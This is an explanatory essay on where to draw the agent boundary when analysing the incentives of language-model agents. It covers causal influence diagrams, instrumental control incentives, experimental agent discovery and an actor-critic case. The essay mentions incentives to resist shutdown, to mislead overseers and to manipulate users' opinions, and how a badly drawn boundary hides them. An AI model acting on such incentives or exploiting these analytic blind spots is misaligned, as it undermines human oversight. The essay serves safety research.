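# Where to draw the agent boundary in incentive analysis of language-model systems

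## What does an incentive analysis of a language-model system need to decide first?

Incentive analysis predicts behaviour from goals. An analyst names a decision-maker, lists what its choices can affect, and works out which of those things it would gain by influencing. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess player, who often has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen. The same holds for a chess program. The analyst can say so without knowing how the program works inside, by assuming that it is good at achieving its goal, but the prediction is only as reliable as that assumption.

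AI safety researchers use incentive analysis to ask whether a system would gain by preventing its own shutdown or misleading the people who check its work. The decision-maker is easy to identify in a chess program, but much harder to identify when a language model runs inside other software, as in a coding agent.

### A coding agent, piece by piece

A programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent is built around a model, a trained network with fixed weights that maps a text input to a probability distribution over text outputs. One use of the model on one input is a call. On its own, the model answers one prompt and stops, with no loop and no memory between calls, according to Hugging Face's glossary for practitioners, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026).

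The model keeps going only because of the software around it, called the scaffold. The scaffold builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the bug report and some of the code. The model outputs a proposed action in a structured format, perhaps a request to run the test suite. A tool is a program that the scaffold can execute in response to such a request, so the scaffold runs the tests and stores the result in memory. Some memory is just the history of the run so far, which the scaffold pastes into the next prompt, and some is stored in files that outlast the run and are retrieved when they seem relevant. The scaffold then builds a new prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the task ends or an operator stops it. A run is the whole sequence of model calls and tool uses for one task.

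*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cycle to three steps: plan, act and observe. It adds that the surrounding software may contain approval checkpoints, which control how much the agent can do on its own.

Between runs, in a slower cycle, developers read the logs and then reword the prompt, remove a tool that caused trouble, change the stopping rule, or train the model further on runs they have scored. The next version of the agent behaves differently because of how the last one behaved. The deployment loop consists of the model, the scaffold, and the users, operators and developers who respond in this way. Some of these responses no longer need a person. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, lists research projects that automate the revision of scaffolds or optimise them against benchmarks.

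Many engineers say "harness" where others say "scaffold", and some use the two words for different parts. Hugging Face uses "scaffold" for what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, output format) and "harness" for what runs the loop. Reid and colleagues use "harness" the same way, but use "scaffold" for the extra software that connects the model to tools, memory and planning modules. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues that the two can't be cleanly separated in practice, because the running software keeps reassembling the material that was supposed to be fixed beforehand. The distinction matters little for incentive analysis, since both parts are code outside the weights, and "scaffold" can refer to both.

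### Four candidates for the decision-maker

An agent boundary separates what an analysis counts as the decision-maker from what it counts as the environment. An analyst could draw this boundary in at least four places for the coding agent.

| Decision-maker | What it includes | What falls in the environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One call | The model producing one output from one input | The prompt, memory, tools, every other call of the same run, the operator, the developers |
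| The model across a run | All the model's outputs for one task, taken together | The scaffold's code, the memory store, the tools, the codebase, the people |
| The model with its scaffold | The outputs, plus prompt construction, memory, retry rules and the stopping rule | The codebase and other outside services, the operator, the developers |
| The deployment loop | All of that, plus the users, operators and developers who respond to it, and retraining | Everyone and everything else the software touches |

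Some of these placements are odd when followed through. If the decision-maker is one call, then a note that the same weights wrote two minutes earlier belongs to the environment, on the same footing as a message from the operator. If it is the model across the run, the model's outputs are on one side of the line and the memory that holds them is on the other, where the scaffold may shorten or summarise them before the next call. (How much of the control lies with each is a large question, and depends on the scaffold.)

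In the third row, tools fall partly inside the boundary and partly outside it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, count tool definitions, retry logic and credential handling as part of the software around the model, and the state that the tools change as part of the environment. This division seems sensible, since it puts the interface for editing a file inside the boundary and the file outside. Even the deployment loop leaves some people out. Zhu and Cai distinguish people who delegate a task from people who are only affected by it, such as the customers of a shop whose payment code the agent has rewritten.

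Engineers mostly use "agent" to mean the model together with its scaffold. *Harness Engineering* traces the slogan "Agent = Model + Harness" to a series that the engineer Trivedy wrote for the software company LangChain in early 2026. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single model call with no outside action as a degenerate case of an agent. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) goes further and locates agency in the coupling between the model and what surrounds it. Zhu and Cai analyze an even wider unit, a "configured system" of model, harness, environment and delegating user.

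There is a good reason for this habit. Zhu and Cai point to SWE-agent, a coding system whose designers gave the model purpose-built commands for navigating and editing code, and to the finding that such interface choices can change performance while the model stays the same. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and interface together. But it does not follow that an incentive analysis should treat the combination as the agent making the choices. A component can affect performance without having anything to gain from it, as tyres affect a racing car's lap time.

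### Causal influence diagrams

To say anything exact about incentives, analysts draw a causal influence diagram. The diagram is a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node is a variable, something that could turn out one way or another, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. The nodes come in three kinds:

- A *decision* node, which analysts usually draw as a square, is a variable that the decision-maker sets.
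- A *chance* node, a circle, is a variable that the world sets, possibly at random, given the nodes with arrows into it.
- A *utility* node, a diamond, is a number that the decision-maker does better by making larger. No arrows leave it.

An arrow into a chance or utility node represents a causal effect, while an arrow into a decision node is an information link. It means that when the decision-maker chooses, it knows the value of the variable the arrow comes from.

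One step of the coding agent can be drawn with four nodes. The current state of the code has an information link to the proposed edit, because the model sees the code before proposing the edit. The current state and the edit together determine the new state, which determines whether the tests pass, which is the utility. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) introduces the formalism with a diagram of the same shape. The formalism is still in use, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) builds its argument on the same three kinds of node.

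The arrows in the diagram cannot form a cycle, so the analyst has to unroll the agent's loop in time, with separate nodes for the first prompt, the first output and the first tool result, and so on for each later call.

For every chance and utility node, the full model specifies a function that determines the node's value from its incoming arrows. For a decision node, it specifies only what the decision-maker can see and what options it has. The missing function is the decision rule, and a policy is a decision-maker's full set of decision rules. Once somebody specifies a policy, the decision behaves like any other variable and the model yields ordinary probabilities. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total of the utility nodes.

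### The instrumental control incentive

The instrumental control incentive, which *Agent Incentives* (2021) introduced, is the most important concept for questions about shutdown and oversight. A decision-maker has this incentive on a variable if it can gain or lose utility by influencing that variable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) treats it as the formal version of an instrumental goal, which matters only as a means to something else.

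A decision-maker has an incentive to influence a variable only if it can influence that variable and the variable affects its utility. Carey and colleagues criticise an earlier definition that left out the first requirement. Under that definition, a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, because a resignation would win the game, even when no move could bring one about.

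They then give an exact definition, under the shorter name "control incentive". Let $D$ be the decision, $X$ the variable in question and $U$ the utility. Write $X_d$ for the value that $X$ would take if the decision were $d$. Write $U_{X_d}$ for the utility that would result if $X$ took that value while the decision itself stayed as the policy prescribes. There is an incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some observation $o$ that can actually occur and some alternative decision $d$ for which

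$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o].$$

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, offer a more intuitive picture in which the decision-maker has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through $X$, and the other affects it by every other route. The incentive exists if the first copy affects utility.

You can tell where incentives can arise by looking at the diagram, without calculating those expectations. *Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if some chain of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility node.

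*Agent Incentives* illustrates this with a system that recommends posts to a user, which comes down to three nodes:

posts shown → user's opinions → clicks

The posts are the decision, the user's opinions are a chance node, and the clicks are the utility. The opinions lie on the path from posts to clicks, so the system can have an incentive to influence them. Suppose provocative posts lead to strong opinions and plain posts lead to mild ones, and that a user with strong opinions clicks five times a day while a user with mild ones clicks twice. The optimal policy shows provocative posts and gets five clicks a day. If the opinions had instead been what they would be under plain posts, it would have gotten two. Because these totals differ, the system meets the definition of having an incentive to influence opinions, even though no one designed it to do so.

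The criterion tests whether a diagram allows an incentive. No choice of numbers can produce the incentive if the chain of arrows is missing, and some choice does if the chain is present, though others may not. For example, if the user clicked five times a day whatever their opinions, the incentive would vanish but the diagram would look the same. The chain also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and Everitt and colleagues list measuring a decision-maker's degree of influence as future work. The definition describes optimal policies, so it doesn't establish whether a real system finds such a policy and follows it.

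### The arrows do not mark the decisions

In the recommender example somebody had already declared the posts a decision and the clicks a utility. For the coding agent that declaration is the hard part. Take a short stretch of a run in which the model's first output includes a note, the scaffold saves the note, and a later call reads it:

first output → saved note → second output → tests pass

Suppose everyone agrees on these arrows. An analyst who draws the boundary around the first call marks the first output as the decision. The second output comes from the same weights, but the analyst treats it as a chance node, a part of the world that follows a fixed rule. If the utility is passing tests, the saved note and the second output both lie on the path from the first output to the utility, so the diagram allows the first call an incentive to influence each of them.

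Changing the utility can also change the result, even when the boundary stays the same. For example, if the developers trained the model by grading each reply separately, the analyst might use the grade of the first output as the utility for the first call. That grade depends only on the reply, so no chain of arrows leads from the saved note to the grade. The incentive on the note is gone, although the deployed system is exactly the same. The weights don't determine which utility is right. The diamond could represent fixing the user's bug, the reward used in training, or revenue for the company that sells the agent.

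Drawing the boundary around the whole run makes both outputs decisions of one agent. The arrow from the note to the second output becomes an information link, something like a reminder to oneself. The simple criterion no longer applies, because it covers only one decision. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to get back to a single decision. An analyst can assume that every decision but one follows a fixed policy, or can treat the whole policy as one large decision that sets all the decision rules at once. They note that fixed policies are a poor assumption when the other decisions would in fact adapt. Merging the decisions works only where there is one agent, and the analyst can then no longer tell which decision an incentive belongs to.

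In a language-model system, the choice between these two techniques sets the agent boundary. Fixing all the other decisions draws it around one call, and merging them draws it around the run. An analyst who picks whichever technique is easier to compute is therefore also choosing which decision-maker to analyse.

The wider boundaries raise the same difficulty with more nodes. If the scaffold is inside the boundary, the rule for what to save may itself be a decision, and it is then unclear what it would mean for the system to have an incentive to influence its own memory. Including the developers makes their prompt revisions decisions too, presumably with a utility that has little to do with one test suite.

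The analyst even has to choose which variables to include. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues call this the frame of the model, and hold that agency is relative to it. In their example, Mr Jones decides whether to water his lawn. If his sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model whose only variables are the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around the garden.

Analysts have often made these choices with little argument. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) write that the causal model is "often just assumed by the modeler", and warn that mistakes at this stage can carry over into the safety analysis. They propose identifying decisions by experiment, using a mechanised causal graph, an enlarged diagram that also shows how decision rules respond to changes in the world. The analyst still has to choose which variables to start from, and for the coding agent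 that list could stop at one call or extend to the developers.

An analyst first needs to decide which part of a deployed language-model system counts as the decision-maker. It could be one call, the model across a run, the model with its scaffold, or the whole deployment loop. Where these choices lead to different conclusions about shutdown and oversight, the analyst also needs to decide whether one of them is correct or whether the right boundary depends on what the analyst is trying to find out.

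## How can experiments reveal which part of a system makes decisions?

Kenton and colleagues propose an experimentally testable definition of an agent. Agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would probably change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

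A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe does the job perfectly, but it isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Somebody who looked only at the result might still conclude that the rock was there for a purpose.

An analyst can apply the definition without knowing in advance which part of a system makes decisions or what it is trying to achieve, so the definition might help with a coding agent, where both are unclear. The analyst also doesn't need a view about machine consciousness. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition as a functional account of agency, which concerns what a system does rather than any experience it may have.

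The firm could adapt only because it found out about the change. Most of the methods below are meant to distinguish changes that a system has a chance to adapt to from changes that it doesn't.

### The mouse on the ice

The main worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy. The mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75, and slips to the opposite square with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. Finding the cheese is worth 1 to the mouse and missing it is worth 0. The causal influence diagram is a chain:

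direction chosen → position → cheese found

If the mouse chooses right, it can arrive there and find the cheese, with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or slip to the left and find the cheese there, with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, for a total of 0.70. The same calculation for choosing left gives 0.30, so the mouse should choose right.

Now suppose an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1. The two totals swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. Changing the ice can have the same effect. If the mouse slips three times out of four, it should head away from the cheese's usual side, because it will probably slip to the other one.

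Write $p$ for the probability that the mouse moves as intended and $q$ for the probability that the cheese is on the right. Then

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

Going right is better when $p$ and $q$ are both above one half or both below it. If either equals one half, the direction makes no difference.

| Moves as intended | Cheese on the right | Going right finds it | Going left finds it |
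| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

In the bottom row, the ice has become slicker and the mouse does worse, but right is still the better choice, so a perfectly informed mouse doesn't change its behaviour. An experimenter who tried only that change would see no response and might wrongly conclude that the ice doesn't matter to the mouse. One change that produces a response is enough to show adaptation, but finding no response is only as convincing as the range of changes the experimenter tried.

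### Interventions that a system can adapt to

The three-node chain has no node for how icy the floor is or where the cheese usually is, which are facts about how one variable depends on another. Kenton and colleagues give each of these facts its own node, called a mechanism variable, and call the original variables "object-level". Every object-level variable has exactly one mechanism: the iciness, $p$, for the mouse's position; the cheese distribution, $q$, for finding the cheese; and the mouse's decision rule for the direction chosen.

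The resulting diagram is a mechanised causal graph. Each mechanism has an arrow to the variable it governs, and mechanisms can also have arrows to one another. For the mouse, these are

iciness → decision rule ← cheese distribution

and they represent the mouse's adaptation. Causal modellers usually leave out arrows of this kind, on the assumption that mechanisms are independent. Air temperature depends on altitude, for example, and two countries can have very different mountains while the physical law linking height to temperature is the same in both. A decision rule is different, because the mouse settled on it in light of the ice and the cheese. (The object-level arrows can't form a cycle, but the arrows between mechanisms can, as when two competing firms each set prices in response to the other's pricing rule.)

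To see how an experimenter would intervene on a mechanism, suppose the mouse goes through the same three squares many times and learns only from earlier rounds. After it has finished learning, the experimenter pushes it into the left square in a single round. This is an object-level intervention. It changes the mouse's position, but the mouse had no warning and couldn't have planned for it. A mechanism intervention changes how things work in every round, say by putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and gives the mouse time to learn. The experimenter then measures the decision rule by watching many rounds after the mouse's behaviour has settled. (Strictly, this would take infinitely many.)

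*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) makes the same distinction in game-theoretic terms, between interventions made before the players select their policies and those made afterwards. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends it to cases where each player sees only some of the interventions. Such cases should be common in language-model systems, since a developer can easily announce a change in one call's prompt and omit it from the next.

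For the coding agent, overwriting one test result in one run is an object-level intervention. Replacing the test suite for all future tasks is a mechanism intervention, provided that information about the change can reach the system. It could do so through the prompt, files the system keeps between runs, or further training. The choice among these partly determines which part of the system the experiment tests. Describing the new tests in the prompt gives the model a chance to adapt within a run, while retraining the model on them also tests the training process.

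### Telling ends from means

The mouse responds to the ice and to where the cheese is placed, but it wants only the cheese. The mouse's position matters as a way to reach the cheese. An experiment that showed only these two responses would not reveal which variable is the utility.

To find out, the experimenter needs to be able to cut a variable loose from its causes. A *structural mechanism intervention* on a variable $V$ sets its mechanism to some value $\tilde v$ for which $V$ no longer depends on its object-level parents:

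$$\Pr(V \mid \text{parents of } V, \text{do}(\tilde v)) = \Pr(V \mid \text{do}(\tilde v)).$$

Here "do" means that the experimenter sets the value from outside. For example, the experimenter could intervene on whether the mouse finds the cheese by feeding the mouse half the time, wherever it ends up. Because this intervention acts on the mechanism, the mouse can learn about it and adapt.

Now take an arrow from the mechanism of a variable $W$ to the mechanism of a variable $V$. It is a terminal edge if it passes two tests:

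- After the experimenter cuts off everything that $W$ affects, the mechanism of $V$ still responds to the mechanism of $W$.
- After the experimenter cuts off everything that $V$ affects, the mechanism of $V$ no longer responds to the mechanism of $W$.

If a decision rule responds to $W$ even when $W$ has no further effects, $W$ matters for its own sake. If the response disappears when the decision has no effects, the rule was responding because of what the decision could cause.

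One experiment tests whether the arrow from iciness to the mouse's decision rule is terminal. The mouse's position affects only whether it finds the cheese, so the experimenter cuts that link by feeding the mouse half the time wherever it stands. Going left and going right now both yield cheese with probability 0.5, however slippery the floor is. The mouse no longer has a reason to change direction when the iciness changes, so its decision rule stops responding to it. The arrow is therefore not terminal, and the mouse's position matters only as a means to getting cheese.

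The arrow from the cheese distribution to the decision rule does better, because it passes both tests. Finding the cheese affects nothing further in the diagram, so the first test has nothing to cut, and the mouse still turns left when the experimenter moves the cheese. For the second test, the experimenter cuts the link between the mouse's chosen direction and its position, using ice so slick that the mouse is equally likely to land on either side whichever way it sets off. The mouse now finds the cheese half the time wherever the cheese is, so it stops changing direction when the cheese moves. The test requires this result, so the arrow is terminal.

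The mouse clearly passes this test, but cutting off the effects of $V$ matters for other systems, because some mechanisms respond to others for no downstream purpose. Suppose a company refits a statistical model of its users every night and uses it to predict clicks. If the users' behaviour changes, so does the predictor. It would change in the same way if nobody used its predictions, so the arrow from the users' behaviour to the predictor fails the test.

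### From experiments to a game graph

Algorithm 1 turns experimental results into a mechanised causal graph with its terminal edges labelled. For each ordered pair of variables, it holds all the other variables fixed, varies the first and checks whether the distribution of the second changes. If it changes under any setting of the others, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first to the second. It then applies both terminal-edge tests to every arrow between mechanisms. It returns an error if the arrows could not belong to a mechanised graph, for example because one variable has two mechanisms.

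The mouse example has three object-level variables and three mechanisms, which makes 30 ordered pairs. Seven of them produce arrows. Two are the links of the original chain, three run from a mechanism to the variable it governs, and two run from the iciness and the cheese distribution to the decision rule. No arrow runs from the decision rule to the iciness, because giving the mouse a different rule doesn't change how icy the floor is.

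The number of experiments grows quickly as variables are added. In the comments under the summary that Kenton and colleagues posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Kenton estimated that the work grows with the square of the number of variables, though he said he had not considered the question in great detail. That estimate covers only the pairs of variables, and the procedure as written also requires trying every combination of settings for the variables held fixed. With ten two-valued variables, there are 90 ordered pairs, and for each pair the other eight variables have 256 possible settings. An experimenter who wants to rule out an arrow has to try all 256. Faster methods of causal discovery exist, though they usually need extra assumptions.

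Algorithm 2 converts the labelled graph into a game graph, meaning a causal influence diagram for one or more agents:

- If a variable's mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, the variable is a decision.
- If a variable's mechanism has an outgoing terminal edge, the variable is a utility.
- Any other variable is a chance node.
- Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if some chain of terminal edges connects them, whichever way the edges point.

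The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, from the cheese distribution to the decision rule. Algorithm 2 therefore labels the direction chosen as a decision, finding the cheese as a utility and the position as a chance node, which recovers the original diagram. If a graph has no arrows between mechanisms, it contains no agents, and the algorithm returns an ordinary causal graph. A graph whose terminal edges fall into separate groups contains several agents, as with an actor-critic system, where one component acts and another rates its actions.

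Kenton and colleagues also apply the method to a two-step task in which a human can override each action before it takes effect. Both decision rules have terminal edges from the same utility, so both decisions belong to one agent. An arrow also runs from the override mechanism to the agent's decision rule, because an agent that knows how the human tends to change its actions will generally choose different actions. A safety analyst would want to know about this response, and the object-level diagram doesn't show it.

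Something similar happens with recommender systems, and there it undermines a safety argument. *Agent Incentives* proposed that a recommender system would have no incentive to influence its users' opinions if its utility was the number of clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, in place of actual clicks. In the diagram for this design, no chain of arrows leads from the posts through the changed opinions to the utility, so by the path criterion there is no instrumental control incentive. Kenton and colleagues point out that the conclusion depends on where the click predictor came from. If the company fitted it to the behaviour of past users, then the mechanised graph contains the path

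how users react to posts → click predictor → recommendation policy

and the system does adapt to the way its posts influence people. (The original proposal probably had a different kind of predictor in mind, but the diagram is the same for both.) They conclude that analysts can trust the path criterion only when decision rules are the only mechanisms with incoming arrows. This is a demanding condition for a deployed language model. Developers revise prompts, graders and stopping rules in response to what users and models do, and each such revision is a mechanism responding to another mechanism.

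### Predicting what an experiment would find

Algorithm 3 works in the opposite direction, from an existing game graph to the mechanised causal graph that experiments should recover if the game graph is correct. It gives every variable a mechanism, then draws an arrow from a mechanism to a decision rule whenever changing that mechanism could change which rule is best.

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch developed a test in game theory that uses only the diagram to determine whether an arrow belongs in the graph. The test attaches a hypothetical extra cause to the variable. The arrow belongs if learning the value of that cause could tell you something about the agent's later utilities, even once you know the decision and everything the agent observed when making it. The algorithm marks an arrow as terminal if it comes from the mechanism of one of the agent's utilities and a chain leads from the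 decision to that utility without passing through another of the agent's utilities.

For systems that meet the assumptions below, applying Algorithm 3 and then Algorithm 2 returns the original game graph. Applying them in the reverse order recovers the original mechanised graph only if every mechanism that responds to another mechanism also has an incoming terminal edge. The recommender's click predictor responds to its users but has no such edge, so converting the mechanised graph into a game graph removes the arrow representing that response.

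An analyst can use Algorithm 3 to check a diagram against the real system. In the coding agent example, the first call leaves a note for the second. One analyst might treat the first output as the only decision and passing the tests as its utility. Another might agree about the decision but think the utility is a grade on the first reply alone. Algorithm 3 draws an arrow from the rule for saving notes to the first call's decision rule only for the first analyst's diagram.

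An experimenter could change the scaffold to keep only the first line of each note, let the system adapt, and check whether the important information starts to appear on the first line of the first output. If it does, that counts against the grade diagram. If it doesn't, the tests diagram might be wrong, or the system might not have had enough opportunity to learn that the scaffold was deleting everything after the first line.

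### What the guarantee requires

The main theorem is that Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2 returns the correct game graph for any system that meets five assumptions. In plain words:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, chains of cause and effect tie its decisions and utilities into a single connected group, and no two agents belong to the same group.
2. After any set of mechanism interventions, every agent makes the best choice available to it in every situation, given what the other agents do.
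3. When several decision rules are equally good, an agent always settles ties in the same way, so it never changes its rule without a reason.
4. Only the mechanisms of decisions have incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The proof starts with a real decision with two options, 0 and 1, and a chain of variables leading from it to one of the agent's utilities. Since the experimenter controls every mechanism, she can make each variable on the chain copy the one before, so that the utility equals the agent's choice. An optimal agent then chooses 1. When she reverses the last link, the agent switches to 0, which reveals an arrow from the utility's mechanism to the decision rule. If she disconnects the decision from everything it affects, all decision rules are equally good, and the agent stays with the same one because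 it settles ties consistently. The arrow is therefore terminal. A variable that isn't a utility can't produce such an arrow, because once it is cut off from everything it affects, changing its mechanism makes no difference to how well any agent does.

Finding a decision requires less than this if the analyst can accept false positives. The model must include one of the agent's utilities, or a variable through which the decision affects one. That variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to intervene in a way that changes the best policy and that the agent can respond to.

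Kenton and colleagues regard the assumption about connected groups as the restrictive one and describe the others as more benign. That seems fair for diagrams on paper, but in experiments on a deployed language-model system, the assumptions of optimal adaptation and control over every mechanism seem at least as hard to satisfy.

Real systems adapt imperfectly. If a mouse is slow to learn and keeps heading right for weeks after the cheese has moved, the experimenter finds no arrow and no agent. If the coding agent doesn't respond to a change in a variable, it could be that no part of the system has a goal that involves the variable, that some part does but failed to detect the change, or that it detected the change but couldn't work out what to do. The theorem assumes that the last two don't happen.

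Some evidence suggests that a related kind of inference can still work when an agent behaves imperfectly. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) recovers the causal structure of an environment from how an agent's decision changes under interventions, and the recovery is exact if the agent is optimal. In experiments on simple tasks with two options, the method still identified the causal structure with high accuracy when the agent was allowed to fall well short of the best result. But the method assumes that the decision variable and utility function are already known, and Algorithms 1 and 2 are meant to find both. The result is therefore a reason to hope for a version of the theorem that tolerates imperfect behaviour, but it doesn't establish one.

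Some mechanisms are easier to control than others. An engineer can rewrite the rule for saving notes or swap the test suite in an afternoon, and Kenton and colleagues expect automated discovery to be most feasible where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations. It is much harder to set how the operator responds to a strange log entry, or why developers retrain a model. An experimenter can stage these, but the system then has to learn about the staged version and adapt to it as it would to the real one. The wider the boundary an analyst wants to test, the more of these hard-to-set mechanisms the experiment has to control.

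The requirement of connected groups rules out agents that share a utility, which Algorithm 2 merges into one agent. It also rules out an agent that affects its own utility only through another agent's policy. For example, suppose one neighbour decides whether to lend her tools, and another decides whether to give her vegetables. He doesn't see whether she lent anything today, but he knows how readily she lends, and he is generous to people who lend often. No causal chain leads from today's loan to her vegetables, but her decision rule affects them through his. In a diagram with this structure, Algorithm 2 wrongly labels her decision and her utility as chance nodes. The paper leaves open which agents learn to exert influence in this way. The question matters for language models because developers decide whether to leave a model alone based on its general conduct.

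Before running any of these experiments, an analyst also has to sort the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms. Ryan Carey, who co-wrote *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, raised this requirement in the same comment thread under the post by Kenton and colleagues. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted that such questions have right or wrong answers. He thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than how to identify them. Tom Everitt, his co-author on that paper, agreed that the method needs the division, but argued that the division arises naturally when the same situation repeats.

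Another reader of the post by Kenton and colleagues objected that capable agents can revise a policy in response to a single event. If so, the mouse example's separation between learning across rounds and acting within one no longer holds. This objection has some force for language models, which can read about a change halfway through a run and act on it immediately.

Everitt's broader answer was that nobody should expect an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment, at least not yet. He thinks the experiments are valuable mainly because somebody could run them in principle, which ties claims about agents to something testable. The published claims have also become more careful. The abstract of the journal version, reproduced in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), describes a way of discovering "the presence of agents" from data, "given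 a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

### Behavioural measures of agency

An older approach needs no interventions at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's recorded behaviour. One describes the system as a device, with a rule that maps inputs to outputs. The other describes it as an agent, with a goal and a tendency to take the best action for reaching it. If $M_d$ and $M_g$ are the probabilities that the device and agent explanations give to the recorded behaviour, and both explanations start out equally likely, then

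$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

One experiment tested whether the movements of a triangle on a small grid with coloured balloons were better explained as those of an agent pursuing a goal or a device simply reacting to its surroundings. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was favoured by more than 900 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was strongly favoured. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because clumsy pursuit of a goal explained its path better than any simple reaction to the surroundings.

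Kenton and colleagues have two objections. First, the method uses only what a system actually does, so a lucky fit can be misread as a purpose. If a rock fits a pipe to the millimetre, that fit is a coincidence under the hypothesis that the rock is a device, but exactly what you would predict if the rock had the goal of blocking the pipe. Second, when a system has very few possible behaviours, there is nothing to compress, so describing it in terms of a goal can't be shorter.

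The mouse example shows how serious this second problem can be. Suppose the mouse always starts in the same place and has gone right all $T$ times. The formulas that Orseau and colleagues use for the grid give this record a probability of $1/(T+1)$ whether the mouse is a device that reacts to its surroundings or an agent that wants cheese. Watching the mouse for longer therefore wouldn't help distinguish the two. Moving the cheese once and giving the mouse time to learn would settle the question.

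A behavioural measure can show how goal-directed a system is, whereas Algorithms 1 and 2 give only a yes or a no. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) criticises the algorithms for this, and also objects to labelling the mechanism variables by hand. (MacDermott and Everitt worked on both papers.) Its measure is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues some goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that can see the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always moves towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

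To compute this score, the analyst needs a record of past behaviour and must also be able to run other policies in the same environment. The score also depends on which situations the system meets, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and then spend their time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might help by separating a system's true goals from goals that merely fit its behaviour so far.

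An analyst has to draw the system's boundary before applying either of these behavioural measures. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with a stream of inputs and outputs, and MacDermott and colleagues start from a hypothesised set of decision variables. For the coding agent, the analyst could draw the boundary around one call, a whole run or the model with its scaffold, and then compute a score for each.

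## How can two boundaries give opposite verdicts on the same system?

An analyst who draws the agent boundary in the wrong place can conclude that no part of a system has an incentive to influence the world, even though the system as a whole clearly steers it. Kenton and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Their program has two parts that both learn, and the conclusion depends on whether the analyst treats only one part as an agent, each part as a separate agent, or the two together as a single agent. Language-model scaffolds can divide work similarly, with one call writing something and another grading it.

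### An actor and its critic

In an actor-critic system, the critic predicts how much reward each available action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. In the simplest version, the actor acts only once. Its action $A$ affects the state of the world $S$, which determines the reward $R$. The critic's output $Q$ is a list of predicted rewards, one for each action. The two parts have different utilities:

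$$Y = Q(A), \qquad W = -(R - Y)^2.$$

The actor's utility $Y$ is the critic's prediction for the action the actor takes. The critic's utility $W$ is zero when that prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise.

Suppose a robot can push a block along a shelf either gently or hard. A gentle push leaves the block near the front, for a reward of 2, and a hard push sends it to the back, for a reward of 5. A critic that has learned these rewards predicts 2 for gentle and 5 for hard. The actor pushes hard, so $Y$ and $R$ are both 5 and $W$ is 0. If the critic had predicted 4 for the hard push, the actor would still have pushed hard, but $W$ would have been −1.

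Neither part has the reward as its utility, yet together they get the block to the back of the shelf. They also adapt. If somebody oils the shelf, a hard push knocks the block off, for a reward of 0, and a gentle push slides it to the back. Until the critic relearns, the actor keeps pushing hard, because the critic still predicts a higher reward for a hard push. Then the critic's predictions become 5 for gentle and 0 for hard, and the actor switches to pushing gently.

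### Christiano's objection

In 2019, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned in a private communication whether incentive analysis was reliable, because there is an apparently reasonable way to draw this system that gives the wrong answer. The diagram treats only the critic as an agent. The critic's predictions are the decision, $W$ is the utility, and the actor's choice is a chance node, part of the world that the critic is trying to predict. Two chains of arrows lead to $W$:

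critic's predictions → prediction for the chosen action → accuracy

action → state → reward → accuracy

An instrumental control incentive on a variable requires a chain from the decision through that variable to the utility. The state and the reward both affect the critic's accuracy, but no chain leads from the critic's predictions to either of them, so the diagram shows no incentive to influence them. An analyst who relied on this diagram would conclude that the robot isn't trying to move the block.

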